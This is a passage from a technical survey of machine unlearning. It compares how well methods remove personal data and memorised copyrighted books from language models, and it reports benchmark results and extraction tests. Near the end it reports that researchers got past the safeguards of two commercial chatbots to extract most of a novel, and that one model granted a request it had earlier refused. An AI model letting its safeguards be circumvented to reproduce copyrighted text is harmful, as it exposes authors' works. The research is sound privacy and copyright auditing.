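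One of their examples, from the news half of MUSE, also shows why repeated sampling needs a reference. The question is which number will replace bus route 666 to Hel in Poland, and the answer is 669. After NPO, the greedy answer was irrelevant text, but the worst of 64 random answers contained 669. The worst answer from the retrained reference contained it too, although that model had never seen the article. A number close to 666 is a fairly natural guess, so 64 attempts can easily include the right one by chance. The problem is worse for blood types, where eight random guesses include the right type about two-thirds of the time and 64 almost always do. Repeated sampling is therefore most informative for long identifiers, or when the reference gets the same number of attempts.

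### Leaks that return with help

In *PrivUn*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether unlearned personal data can be recovered. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on Enron emails and news articles, then applied 19 unlearning methods. They asked each model for a named person's details, first directly, then with a few examples of such questions and their correct answers in the prompt, and finally after fine-tuning the model on 50 examples. An answer counted as a leak only if it contained the exact item. The table gives the leak rates, in per cent, for the forget set, which held a fifth of the personal data.

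| Model | Direct question | Examples in the prompt | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 14.5 | 29.9 | 60.6 |
| Retrained reference | 0.02 | 5.0 | 13.1 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.5 | 0.5 | 54.3 |
| NPO | 0.5 | 0.2 | 56.8 |
| DPO | 0.0 | 30.6 | 66.0 |
| Training to say "I don't know" | 16.7 | 32.6 | 67.7 |
| RMU | 0.0 | 0.0 | 18.3 |

DPO looks perfect when tested only with direct questions, but a few examples in the prompt brought back 30.6 per cent of the data. Gradient ascent and NPO withstood the examples but leaked after fine-tuning. For 15 of the 19 methods, the leak rate was more than 50 percentage points higher after fine-tuning than for direct questions. RMU came closest to the reference, but its score for answering questions about the retained news articles fell from 27.4 to 8.4. Some methods increased the leakage. One method trained on questions paired with other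 people's answers, as well as on the retain set, and leaked 40.7 per cent in response to direct questions, almost three times as much as the model before unlearning.

The fine-tuning comparison is slightly uneven because the retrained reference received three passes over the 50 examples and gradient ascent received ten. This may have widened the gap between them, but it can't be the whole explanation, because NPO also received three passes.

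Two things may explain the reference's own 13.1 per cent. Many Enron addresses follow a pattern that a model can pick up from a few examples, and the emails have been public for years, so Llama may have trained on some of them before the experiment. When Chen and colleagues repeated the tests on the birthplaces and birth dates of TOFU's invented authors, the reference leaked nothing in the first two tests and 2.1 per cent after fine-tuning. The model unlearned with gradient ascent also leaked nothing in the first two, but 26.2 per cent after fine-tuning. This is cleaner evidence than the Enron result that gradient ascent had left some of the information in the model.

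The fine-tuning test matters more when people outside the company can change the model. If a developer publishes the weights, anyone with modest equipment can fine-tune them, and some companies sell fine-tuning for models they keep private. If nobody outside the company can alter a chatbot, a person whose number is in it has more reason to care about the other two tests.

Ordinary updates to a model can also make personal data extractable, without any attacker. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) inserted Enron email addresses into Wikipedia text, each address only once, and fine-tuned a version of GPT-2 on it. After every tenth of the training, they gave the model 25,000 prompts and recorded which addresses came out. In 177 cases, an address did not come out soon after the model had trained on it, but did after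 the model had trained on other text. When they repeated the later training without text that resembled the names in those addresses, all but 10 of the addresses did not come out.

They also found that removing one person's data and retraining could make another person's data extractable. A developer who tests only for the data of people who asked for deletion would miss this. A test result also may not hold after the next round of training.

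### When the probability is too low

Even if a model never outputs a postcode, whatever the prompt, an auditor with access to the weights can still examine the probability of every token it might have written. Hu and colleagues did this with a model that had unlearned the postcodes of five invented people through gradient ascent, combined with a penalty for changing its predictions on the retain set. When asked for the postcodes, the model wrote meaningless strings of digits, and the average error was 1.00, the highest possible. Yet the auditor recovered nearly 97 per cent of the postcodes, because unlearning had made the correct tokens identifiable by ranking them below all the wrong ones.

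This happens because gradient ascent keeps lowering the probability of the correct tokens without directly lowering that of the others. Further training with a closely related method degraded the model's ordinary answers while improving the auditor's recovery.

The 97 per cent appears to be a share of characters rather than of complete postcodes. The error function compares single characters, and 97 per cent of 20 answers (five people, four questions each) is not a whole number. The sample is small, and the auditor knew the format of a postcode and which unlearning method the developer had used. But the same procedure did no better than chance on a model retrained without the five postcodes, so the information must have come from the original training, through the unlearning.

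In models trained to say "I don't know", the correct answer usually remained near the top of the ranking, just below the refusal. When the auditor ruled out refusals, the average error on years of birth fell from 0.82 to 0.03. The auditor recovered less from models trained with NPO, presumably because NPO's training signal fades once an answer has become unlikely. A wider search still found candidates closer to the true postcode than the same number of random guesses did. Rounding the weights to lower precision, which can revive forgotten general knowledge, recovered little of this data on its own. The auditor recovered nothing after some runs of gradient ascent, but those models had become useless for everything else.

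An unnaturally low probability is also a trace of the personal data. A model that has never seen a person's insurance number should give the ten digits about equal probability at each position. If one digit has a probability of one in a million and the other nine share the rest, training has almost certainly targeted that digit.

This affects how one should read the forgetting score in *PrivUn*, which measures how far unlearning lowers the probability of the personal data:

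forgetting score = log(probability before unlearning) − log(probability after unlearning)

The probability of an email address is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. If an address has five tokens, each with a probability of 0.8 before unlearning and 0.1 afterwards, the probability of the whole address falls from about 0.33 to 0.00001, and the forgetting score is 10.4 with natural logarithms. Chen and colleagues introduced the score because their fine-tuning results depended on which 50 examples they used. Unlike a ROUGE score for the whole answer, it covers only the tokens of the personal data, and it can detect changes too small to affect any answer.

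Chen and colleagues treat a higher forgetting score as better, but Hu and colleagues' findings imply that this can hold only up to a point. If the retrained reference model also assigns each token a probability of 0.1, the ideal score is 10.4. A score of 30 would mean that the method had suppressed the address too much, perhaps making it stand out to anyone who can inspect the probabilities. Jang and colleagues' rule has the same problem because it sets an upper limit for both of its scores but no lower limit.

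### What membership tests can still show

Membership inference, which estimates whether a text was in a model's training data, is one possible check on deletion. One common version, Min-K, averages the log probabilities of the least likely tokens in a text, for example the lowest 20 per cent. Text from the training data tends to contain fewer very unlikely tokens than unseen text, so it tends to score higher. Researchers usually summarize the result as an AUC, the probability that a random text from the training data scores higher than a random unseen one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

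Chen and colleagues left Min-K out of *PrivUn*. They argue that it scores whole texts, whereas a leak occurs only if the model produces a particular item, possibly in answer to a question that appears nowhere in the training data. They also found that Min-K's AUC on the forget set barely changed, from 0.436 before unlearning to 0.424 afterwards, even though several methods had cut leakage on direct questions from 14.5 per cent to below 0.5 per cent.

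The first of these numbers is more damaging because Min-K failed to detect the emails in the original model, which had certainly trained on them. A test that misses data known to be there cannot confirm that the data is gone. This problem is probably not limited to one experiment. Luo and colleagues tried eight membership tests on text around email addresses in 25 languages, and all performed close to chance.

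An AUC below 0.5 can also mean that the comparison texts are unsuitable. If they are easier to predict than the deleted texts, the score will be low whether or not the model was trained on the deleted texts. In *Deletion You Can Check*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) tested this by retraining small models without the deleted records. The retrained models scored close to 0.5 on ArxivMIA but 0.122 on BookMIA, both standard datasets for membership tests. An auditor who expected 0.5 on BookMIA would have rejected a model that had never been trained on the records.

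Membership tests can still be useful when the auditor has such a reference and uses the same comparison texts for both models. Gulati and Wunder tested Llama on ArxivMIA, where the reference had confirmed that 0.5 was the right target. They required an unlearned model to pass the membership test, to show a change specific to the deleted records, and to remain useful. No version they tried of gradient ascent, NPO or a third method met all three conditions. A membership test can also address whether a person's record was in the data at all, which extraction tests leave open. If a model was trained on an addiction clinic's files, revealing that a patient's record was among them could harm the patient, even if the model never outputs a phone number.

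Unlearning can make this leak worse. Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models*, compared models before and after unlearning and found that the differences identified the deleted records better than ordinary membership tests on the original model did. Someone who kept the old model could therefore compare it with the new one to work out whose data the developer had removed. In an experiment with an image classifier, unlearning also made many of the retained examples easier to identify as training data.

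## Which text has to be forgotten to remove a person's data?

Someone who wants her phone number erased will probably send the developer her name and the number. The developer then has to decide whether the forget set should contain only the number, every fact the model has learned about her, or every document that names her. The last choice comes closest to deletion in the classic sense, but those documents usually contain other information too. If a local newspaper quoted her about a flood, forgetting the whole article also means forgetting what it reported about the flood.

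### One fact or the whole person

TOFU only tests whether a model can forget everything about a person. *FAME* (Savelli, La Quatra and colleagues, 2025) also tests whether it can forget single facts. The benchmark describes 1,000 invented actors and film directors, 200 in each of five languages, with 20 facts about each, such as birthplace, first film, home address and phone number. In one version, the forget set contains all the facts about some of the people. In the other, it contains some of the facts about a person, and the model should keep the rest.

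The table gives SacreBLEU scores for a Llama model with one billion parameters. SacreBLEU comes from machine translation and measures, on a scale from 0 to 100, how many words and short word sequences an answer shares with the correct one.

| Model | Whole people: retained | Whole people: forgotten | Single facts: retained | Single facts: forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 80.5 | 79.5 | 79.1 | 79.5 |
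| Retrained reference | 86.3 | 29.2 | 83.6 | 31.3 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain loss | 91.1 | 63.8 | 75.3 | 77.2 |
| Gradient ascent with a penalty for changed predictions | 75.2 | 38.1 | 63.8 | 64.6 |
| Training to say "I don't know" | 92.3 | 0.1 | 89.8 | 65.4 |

Gradient ascent with the penalty separated forgotten people from retained ones fairly well, but with single facts, it damaged those it should have kept as much as those it should have removed. Training the model to say "I don't know" stopped it from answering any questions about the forgotten people, perhaps because the name alone was enough to trigger a refusal. A name isn't enough when the model has to withhold a woman's phone number and still answer questions about her films. The refusals also reveal whose data the developer removed, since the retrained reference gives a made-up address instead of saying "I don't know".

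The difference nearly disappeared on a three-billion-parameter version of Llama. Gradient ascent with a retain loss lowered the score on the forget set by 8.8 points for whole people and 8.4 points for single facts, and neither result came close to the reference. FAME alone is therefore fairly weak evidence that single facts are harder to remove.

### When facts share a passage

Better evidence comes from *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri, 2026), which kept the facts the same and changed only how the training text presented them. Some models trained on a separate text for each fact about an invented person. Others trained on paragraphs that combined several facts, such as a man's year of birth, his job as an airline pilot and the names of his wife and four sons. The researchers then tried to remove one or a few facts per paragraph, using gradient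 ascent and task vectors. The second method trains a copy of the model intensively on the forget set, then changes the original model's weights in the opposite direction.

Wu and colleagues ran each method at many strengths and summarized the trade-off between forgetting and retention in one number. A value of 0.5 means that the model loses wanted and unwanted facts at the same rate. Facts that each had their own text generally scored around 0.6 or higher. Facts from mixed paragraphs scored close to 0.5 in all but one of the main settings, so unlearning them hardly worked. Results improved when the forget set covered whole paragraphs, or when each fact in a paragraph had its own sentence. They suspect that the shared wording links the facts to one another, possibly by attaching them all to the person's name.

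Facts were also harder to remove when the training text stated them in three different ways instead of once, as long as it stated everything else only once. A phone number that appears on a dozen websites is probably harder to remove for the same reason. A company preparing its own fine-tuning data could keep contact details in separate sentences from work history, but it can't do this for text collected from the web, and it can't always predict what people will want removed. These experiments covered only fine-tuned models, so the size of the effect in ordinary pre-training remains uncertain.

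The forget set can also be limited to particular words within a sentence. In *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten*, Zhou, Qiang and colleagues (2026) give the example of an invented author born in Kuwait City, where only the words for the place need to be forgotten. They find such words either by asking ChatGPT or by hiding each word in turn from DistilBERT, a small language model, and treating the word as private if DistilBERT fails to predict it. The second method may miss private details that are easy to predict, such as a common nationality.

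Forgetting only the private words can still damage a model if the method also affects the words around them. When Zhou and colleagues used NPO to make a model forget whole answers about ten TOFU authors, its utility fell from 0.76 to 0.11. Restricting NPO to the private words still reduced utility by 74 per cent, because the general words became less likely as well. The model kept most of its utility only after the researchers trained it to preserve the general words and replaced NPO's loss with one that acts directly on the scores of the private words.

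### Finding the data

A developer with access to the training data can search it for the person. Regular expressions find phone numbers that match a set pattern, such as three digits, a hyphen and seven more digits. Keyword search finds exact spellings of the person's name, and entity detectors label words that look like names, places or organizations. *UnPII* (Jeon, Kwon and Koo, 2026) instead uses a large language model to judge whether a text contains personal data. It cites a study in which language models outperformed the other three approaches in nearly all tests of extracting personal information.

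Each approach has gaps. A pattern for American phone numbers misses a foreign number or one written out in words. A name search misses nicknames and misspellings, and it also returns text about other people with the same name. Searches also miss text that reveals a fact without stating it. Jeon and colleagues give the example of a man who lived in "the city known for the Hollywood sign", which a search for "Los Angeles" would not find. A language model might catch this, but running one over an entire training corpus would be expensive.

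Even a good detector can miss some of the documents that contain a person's data. If a phone number appears in ten documents and a detector finds each with a probability of 95 per cent, independently of the others, the probability that it finds all ten is 0.95^10, or about 60 per cent. *Opt-Out* (2024), a study of removing whole entities, calls isolating the training data about one of them extremely challenging and uses Wikipedia pages as a substitute, but most people who want a phone number erased don't have a Wikipedia page.

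If the training data is unavailable, the developer can prompt the model to list what it learned about the person. Ma, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Entity-Level Unlearning for Large Language Models*, tested how complete such a list would be. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on TOFU, so they had the true list of 20 questions and answers for each author. They then prompted the model to write questions about an author, answer them and check each answer several times, and kept only the answers it consistently confirmed. Unlearning with NPO and a retain loss lowered the average probability of the true answers from 0.99 to 0.03 when the forget set was the true list, but only to 0.51 when it was the model's own list of the same length.

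Lengthening the lists brought diminishing returns. Ma and colleagues scored how closely the lists matched the true facts, and doubling the length from 20 to 40 questions raised the score only from 0.31 to 0.41. The longer lists also took about 36 rounds of questioning instead of six, and most methods did more damage to the rest of the model when they used them.

More systematic questioning may work better. In *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets* (2025), asking about one relation at a time, such as whom Harry Potter defeated, recovered nearly 90 per cent of the target's known facts. The method also preserved more of the model's other knowledge. However, according to the study, it may be impossible to list all the relations in advance. This may matter less for contact details and identity numbers, which come in a limited number of types, than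 for everything a model might know about someone's life.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Anchors to Supervision* that an unlearning request should contain only a name or a short description. If people have to submit the text they want forgotten, they expose it again, and a malicious user could submit somebody else's data or text with a hidden backdoor. Their method repeatedly prompts the model about the person, keeps the details that recur, and uses those to prompt for more. It then generates questions for the forget set, along with questions about related people that the model should still answer.

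They tested this on famous people. NPO lowered the score for knowledge about the targets from 0.68 to 0.33, but it also lowered the score for closely related knowledge from 0.69 to 0.40. Gradient ascent lowered both scores less, to 0.54 and 0.64. Li and colleagues expect invented authors to be harder, because the model has little connected knowledge about them, and private individuals probably resemble those authors more than they resemble celebrities.

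### When the list is incomplete

A developer may have to unlearn personal data when the forget set contains only part of it. Chen and colleagues simulated this in *PrivUn* by giving the unlearning methods only a "known" part of the Enron data and holding back the rest. With a fifth of the data known, gradient ascent reduced the leak rate on direct questions from 14.5 per cent to 0.49 per cent for the known items and 0.43 per cent for the unknown ones. After fine-tuning, the rates rose to 54.3 and 54.7 per cent. Unlearning and fine-tuning therefore each had almost the same effect on both parts. Even with only 5 per cent of the data known, the leak rate on direct questions after unlearning was below 1 per cent for both parts.

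This result may not help a developer with an incomplete list, because all the questions had the same form, "Tell me the [type of data] of [person]". A model that has learned to stop answering such questions would do well on both parts without having lost any particular address. Spreading is also welcome only if the people in the unknown part want their data removed. In a company's staff directory, it could suppress the addresses of colleagues who never asked for removal.

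Chen and colleagues also examined which unlisted items the model forgot most, using the drop in each item's probability. One possible predictor was the similarity of gradients. An item's gradient is a list with one number for every parameter, which gives the effect of a small change in that parameter on the model's error for the item. If two items have similar gradients, the changes that make the model forget one also tend to make it forget the other. The researchers multiplied the matching entries of the two lists and added up the results, a calculation called the dot product. If a and b are the gradients of an unlisted and a listed item, one small step of gradient ascent on the listed item has roughly this effect:

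increase in error on the unlisted item ≈ step size × (a · b)

Some relationship is therefore almost guaranteed at first. But unlearning takes many steps, and the gradients change along the way, so only an experiment can show how strong the relationship is. The correlation coefficient r is 1 for a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 if there is none.

| Similarity between unlisted and listed items | Correlation with forgetting |
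|---|---|
| Gradients, with gradient ascent | 0.73 |
| Gradients, with NPO | 0.55 |
| Internal representations, at the last hidden layer | 0.36 |
| Closeness in the network of who emailed whom | −0.047 |

With gradient ascent, the correlation of 0.73 means that gradient similarity accounts for about half of the variation in forgetting (0.73² ≈ 0.53). The email network does not predict forgetting. One well-connected address had a forgetting score of −3.74, which with natural logarithms means that unlearning made the model about 42 times more likely to produce it. A developer therefore has no reason to expect that adding the addresses of someone's closest contacts to the forget set would help catch what the search had missed.

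Gradients can still help choose among known items. Chen and colleagues ranked items by how well their gradients matched the average gradient, then applied gradient ascent to only the top 10 per cent. After fine-tuning, the leak rate was 32.2 per cent, about the same as when they used a random half of the data. But calculating the average required the full forget set, which a developer with an incomplete list doesn't have.

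Retraining a model without one person's data can make another person's data extractable. Borkar and colleagues also found that adding personal data to the training set could increase memorization of other people's data by up to about 7.5 times. The risk to one person therefore depends partly on text about other people, which would not normally be in that person's forget set.

### Rare details

Most evaluations choose the forget set at random, which makes rare details unlikely to appear in it. In the Enron emails, the Houston area code 713 occurs 135,307 times and the Allentown code 484 occurs once. *Underestimated Privacy Risks for Minority Populations in Large Language Model Unlearning* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests whether such details are harder to unlearn. It uses "minority" to mean any group of records that share a rare value, even if the value has nothing to do with ethnicity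 or religion.

They compared three forget sets of equal size. The first contained random emails with phone numbers. The second contained the same emails with each area code changed to the rarest one, so that any difference in the results had to come from the code. The third contained real emails with the rarest codes. For each set, they ran membership tests on the unlearned model and on a retrained reference, and reported the relative difference, for which zero is ideal. These are the results for GPT-2 with a test based on the model's loss:

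| Model | Random emails | Same emails, rare code | Real emails with rare codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.190 | 0.283 | 0.340 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.089 | 0.140 | 0.127 |
| SCRUB | 0.167 | 0.251 | 0.321 |

SCRUB trains the model to change its original predictions on the forget set and keep them on other data. In most cases across six unlearning methods, three membership tests, three datasets and two models, rare records leaked at least 20 per cent more than random ones.

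The first row shows that much of this gap existed before unlearning, because the model had memorized the rare records more strongly. Gradient ascent roughly halved the leakage for random emails and cut it by more than 60 per cent for the real rare ones, but the rare ones still leaked more. The percentages can mislead, because gradient ascent often overshot on Llama-2, and the rare records then tended to be closer to the ideal of zero than the random ones. As with any membership test, a high score doesn't mean that the model will output the phone number.

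An average over random examples hides such differences because the rare records hardly affect it. Suppose 990 ordinary records each leak with a probability of 1 per cent, and 10 rare ones with a probability of 30 per cent. The average is 1.3 per cent, far below the risk to the 10 people with rare records. Wei and colleagues recommend reporting the worst result among the three forget sets, which seems sensible because each person makes a separate request.

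### Weighting data by harm

Leaking a passport number usually does more damage than leaking someone's gender, but standard unlearning methods treat the two alike. UnPII gives each kind of personal data a risk index between 0 and 1 and multiplies the forget loss by 1 plus that index. The index combines seven scores:

- how precisely the data identifies someone
- how sensitive it is
- how useful it would be to an attacker
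- how easily someone could link it to other data
- how hard it is to change once exposed
- how widely people expose it in normal use
- how serious the legal consequences of a breach would be

The formula multiplies the seven scores and their weights for each attribute, adds a fixed 0.175 per attribute, and compresses the total to below 1. In the published example, gender has an index of 0.173, a phone number 0.404, and a passport number 0.513. The forget loss is therefore only about 1.3 times as strong for the passport number as for gender (1.513 divided by 1.173).

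Because the scores are multiplied, one low score can nearly cancel the others. A ZIP code gets 0.179, barely more than gender. ZIP code, gender and date of birth together get 0.491. This high value seems right, since Jeon and colleagues cite an estimate that these three details can uniquely identify 87 per cent of Americans, but almost all of it comes from the fixed amount for each attribute.

In Jeon and colleagues' tests on invented data, the index improved a combined score for forgetting, utility and generalization by up to 5 per cent, though one version of gradient ascent got worse. The main objection is that somebody has to choose the scores and weights. Jeon and colleagues present this as an advantage because each organization can follow its own policy, but two companies could then reasonably give the same data different protection. In their experiment, GPT-4o assigned the scores, and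 they acknowledge that no legal or other domain expert validated the risk factors. A fixed score for each kind of data also ignores the person's circumstances. A home address has an index of only 0.224, which may suit most people but not someone hiding from a violent former partner.

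## How can one tell that a copyrighted work is no longer reproduced?

A novelist who asks a developer to stop a model from reproducing her book usually objects to the model repeating her sentences. She is less likely to mind if it names her main character or describes the ending, since reviews do the same. Copyright law similarly protects an author's expression but not facts or ideas. Wei, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models*, give the example of a news article that calls Barack Obama the 44th president of the United States. A model that should not recite the article may still state that fact. Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026), in *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, want a model that no longer recites a Harry Potter novel to remember that Harry sleeps in a cupboard under the stairs. A test of unlearning therefore has to score recitation and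 knowledge separately.

### MUSE

Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, did this for the Harry Potter novels and for BBC news articles. As in TOFU, they fine-tuned models that had not trained on these texts before. For the novels, the retain set consisted of pages from a fan encyclopedia about the series. Two of MUSE's scores concern what the model remembers of the forget set:

- Verbatim memory: give the model the opening of a passage and compare its continuation with the true one, using a version of ROUGE-L that also penalizes extra words.
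- Knowledge memory: ask questions that GPT-4 wrote from the passages, and compare the answers with the correct ones in the same way.

These are the results for the novels, on a scale from 0 to 100. The last column is the knowledge score on the fan encyclopedia.

| Model | Reciting the novels | Knowing the novels | Knowing the encyclopedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 99.8 | 59.4 | 66.9 |
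| Retrained reference | 14.3 | 28.9 | 74.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| NPO with a retain loss | 0.0 | 0.0 | 22.8 |
| NPO with a penalty for changed predictions | 17.0 | 25.0 | 44.6 |
| Task vectors | 99.7 | 52.4 | 64.7 |
| Who's Harry Potter | 18.0 | 55.7 | 63.6 |

Gradient ascent reduced the recitation score to zero by destroying the model. The reference still scored 14.3, because any two continuations of the same English passage share some words.

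The method in the last row, Who's Harry Potter, trains a copy of the model further on the novels, identifies which tokens become more probable, and makes those tokens less probable in the original. Lee and colleagues count its result as a failure on knowledge, because they want the model to resemble one never trained on the books. For a publisher who only wants the recitation to stop, it is the best result in the table, because recitation fell almost to the reference's level and the model kept nearly all its knowledge of the story. The method worked less well on the news articles, where recitation fell to 19.7 (the reference scored 20.8) but knowledge of the retained articles fell from 55.2 to 28.3.

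The two scores also overlap a little. One of the knowledge questions that Lee and colleagues print asks what Aunt Petunia tells her son, and the expected answer is her line from the book. A model that has stopped quoting the novel would get this question wrong even if it remembered the scene.

### The probability of a recitation

MUSE scores only one continuation for each opening. Probabilistic extraction instead calculates how probable the true continuation is, without any repeated sampling. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, applied it to whole books as follows:

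1. Take a stretch of 100 tokens from the book. The first 50 are the opening, and the last 50 are the true continuation.
2. Run the model once over all 100 tokens and record the probability it gives to each token of the continuation, given everything before it.
3. Multiply the 50 probabilities. The product is the probability that the model, given the opening, writes exactly this continuation.
4. Call the continuation extractable if the product is at least 0.001, which means that the model would write it about once in a thousand attempts.
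5. Move ten characters forward and repeat until the end of the book.

They let the model choose only among its 40 most probable tokens at each step, a common setting for generating text, and rescaled those tokens' probabilities to sum to 1.

Small differences in per-token probability compound over 50 tokens. If the model gives every true token a probability of 0.9, the product is 0.9^50, or about 0.005, so the passage is extractable and would appear about once in 200 attempts. At 0.85 per token, the product is about 0.0003, or once in 3,400 attempts, which is below the threshold. The threshold corresponds to an average of about 0.87 per token.

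Greedy decoding can miss an extractable passage if even one token of the original text is not the model's first choice. Suppose a passage has 50 tokens, of which 49 have a probability of about 0.915 each and one has a probability of only 0.4. The probability of generating the whole passage by sampling is still about 0.005. But if another token has a probability of 0.5 at the weak position, greedy decoding will always choose that token instead, and an exact-match test will miss the leak. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, found a real case in *The Great Gatsby*. A Llama model with 13 billion parameters had a probability of 0.143 of continuing one passage word for word, or about one attempt in seven, but its greedy output differed slightly from the original.

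Greedy decoding can also recite a passage that random sampling would rarely produce. If each of a passage's 50 tokens has a probability of 0.85, each is the most likely next token, so greedy decoding outputs the whole passage on the first attempt, even though the product of the probabilities is below 0.001. A tester who wants to show that a passage no longer comes out should therefore both run greedy decoding and calculate the passage's probability.

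### What the threshold means

The threshold of 0.001 is a choice meant to separate memorized text from text that a good model could simply predict. In their 2025 study of books, Cooper and colleagues checked it on a novel published after the models were trained. No continuation came close to the threshold except the copyright notice and popular quotations. They also tested Phi 4, whose developer did not train it on whole copyrighted books. The only extractable passages they found in one such book were famous quotations, including verses from the King James Bible.

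Reproducing a short passage is much less reliable evidence of memorization than reproducing a long one. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) prompted OLMo 2 with openings from Wikipedia entries in its training data and from entries dated after its training. With continuations of ten tokens, greedy decoding reproduced 7.54 per cent of the training passages but also about 1.84 per cent of the new ones, which the model could not have memorized. With 50 tokens, the figures were 0.74 and 0.04 per cent. A developer who tests for ten-token matches after unlearning would therefore keep mistaking some text for memorized text. Asking a model to repeat text given in the prompt does not test memorization either, since OLMo 2 did this equally well for text it had trained on and text it had not.

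For whole books, the same researchers compared each title with a newer one by the same author. They removed quotations from older sources from the newer book, then used the highest probability that Llama 3.1 70B gave to any remaining passage as the threshold for the older book. These thresholds ranged from 10^−27 to 10^−21, far below 0.001. By this standard, the model had memorized 68.5 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code*. But only 12.3 per cent of the book had at least a 95 per cent chance of being reproduced word for word within 100,000 attempts. A passage with a probability of 10^−21 would need about 3 × 10^21 attempts to reach the same chance.

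The smaller figure matters to an author who wants the model to stop reciting her work. The larger one could matter if she wants the work deleted, or in a court that, like the Munich court, regards memorized text in the parameters as a copy. An unlearning method that lowers a passage's probability from 0.1 to 10^−10 makes recitation practically impossible, but the passage may still be ten orders of magnitude more probable than any comparable text the model was not trained on.

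### How much of a real book comes out?

To judge whether unlearning has suppressed a text, one must know how much of it the model recited beforehand, and this varies widely. Cooper and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models with public weights on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection that several companies used as training data. They picked half of the books at random, and the other half included popular titles, obscure ones, and works by authors who were suing Meta. For each book, they measured coverage, the share of its characters that lie in at least one continuation the model generates with more than a given probability. The table shows coverage, as a percentage of the book, for the first Harry Potter novel and *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel by one of the plaintiffs.

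| Model | Book | Probability at least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Harry Potter | 90.89 | 75.44 | 43.26 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| Llama 1 65B | Harry Potter | 25.48 | 15.00 | 4.40 |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Pythia 12B | Harry Potter | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.26 |

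Like *Sandman Slim*, most of the books were barely memorized. Llama 3.1 70B could recite only about 0.6 per cent of random passages from the whole collection, even though it had memorized a few books almost completely. An unlearning result for a single book therefore means little without the score before unlearning. Coverage of 0.2 per cent would be a large drop for Harry Potter on Llama 3.1 70B, but hardly any change on Pythia.

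The length of the opening also affects how much text a model can recite. At the usual threshold of 0.001, the same Llama model could recite about 12.5 per cent of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* with 50-token openings and nearly 80 per cent with 800-token openings. A developer who tests only with short openings after unlearning could miss most of the text that the model can still recite.

These tests require the tester to supply half of every passage. To test whether a model could produce a whole book without such help, Cooper and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B only the start of the first Harry Potter novel, "Mr. and Mrs. D", and let it continue from its own output. They used beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial texts at each step instead of one. The model tended to stop at the end of a chapter, so they inserted the next chapter heading each time. The output was a nearly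 exact copy of the book, with a similarity of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect match. They describe this as an extreme case.

Commercial chatbots add refusals and output filters, and testers cannot see their token probabilities. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four of them on 13 books in August and September 2025. They gave each model a sentence or two from the start of a book, asked it to continue, and kept asking for more. Their score, near-verbatim recall, is the share of the book that appears in the output, in order, in nearly exact passages of at least 100 words. For the first Harry Potter novel, the score was 95.8 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 per cent for Grok 3 and 4.0 per cent for GPT-4.1. Gemini and Grok complied with the initial request, while Claude and GPT-4.1 did so only after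 the researchers circumvented their safeguards.

Most of the other attempts recovered no more than 10 per cent of a book, and for one of the 13 books they recovered nothing from any model. They also recovered nothing from a novel published in July 2025, too late for any of the models to have been trained on it. Ahmed and colleagues used different settings for each model and mostly report their best run, so the figures show what is possible but can't be used to rank the models.

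GPT-4.1 recited the first chapter and then refused to continue, so its low figure does not show that it had memorized less. It sometimes later granted a request identical to one it had refused. To learn whether unlearning has made the text less probable, a developer would have to test the model without its filters and refusals. The developer would also have to test it with them in place to learn how much of the text customers can get.

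### Near copies

Exact matching misses a recitation with one comma out of place. In their study of near-verbatim extraction, Cooper and colleagues therefore counted any continuation that could be turned into the true one by changing, inserting or deleting at most five of its 50 tokens. Such variants are too numerous to check one by one, and reliable estimates from random samples could take about 100,000 attempts per passage. Instead, they used a beam search that keeps the 20 most probable partial continuations at every step, then added up the probabilities of the final ones that were close enough to the original. The sum is a lower bound on the true risk, and computing it takes about as much compute as 20 attempts.

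OLMo 2 could reproduce 0.61 per cent of the Wikipedia passages tested when measured by exact greedy matching, and 1.42 per cent when measured by exact probabilistic extraction. Including near copies raised the probabilistic figure to 2.57 per cent. For Llama 2 70B, 1,606 passages from *The Great Gatsby* counted as extractable only when near copies were included. The exact text of 1,289 of these had a probability of zero because at least one of its tokens was not among the model's 40 most likely next tokens. Often the near copy differed from the original only trivially, such as by an extra space after a dash.

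Relying on exact-match scores is a serious problem for testing unlearning, since a method could bring every score to zero by lowering the probability of a single token in each passage, and a reader would see no difference. Wei and colleagues observed a similar problem with MemFree, a filter that blocks any token that would complete a word sequence from a list of protected texts. Misspellings and extra spaces let the model's output pass the filter.

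Their benchmark, CoTaEval, measures similarity in eight ways. Two measures look for exact matches, by the length of the longest match in characters and in words. Five look for near duplicates, among them two versions of ROUGE and the number of edits that separate the two texts. The eighth compares meaning, by having another model turn each text into a list of numbers and calculating how closely the lists agree. CoTaEval also tests whether the model can still answer factual questions about the protected texts. These are results for a Llama-2-7B chat model that Wei and colleagues had fine-tuned on CNN articles:

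| Method | Win rate (%) | Score on questions about the protected articles |
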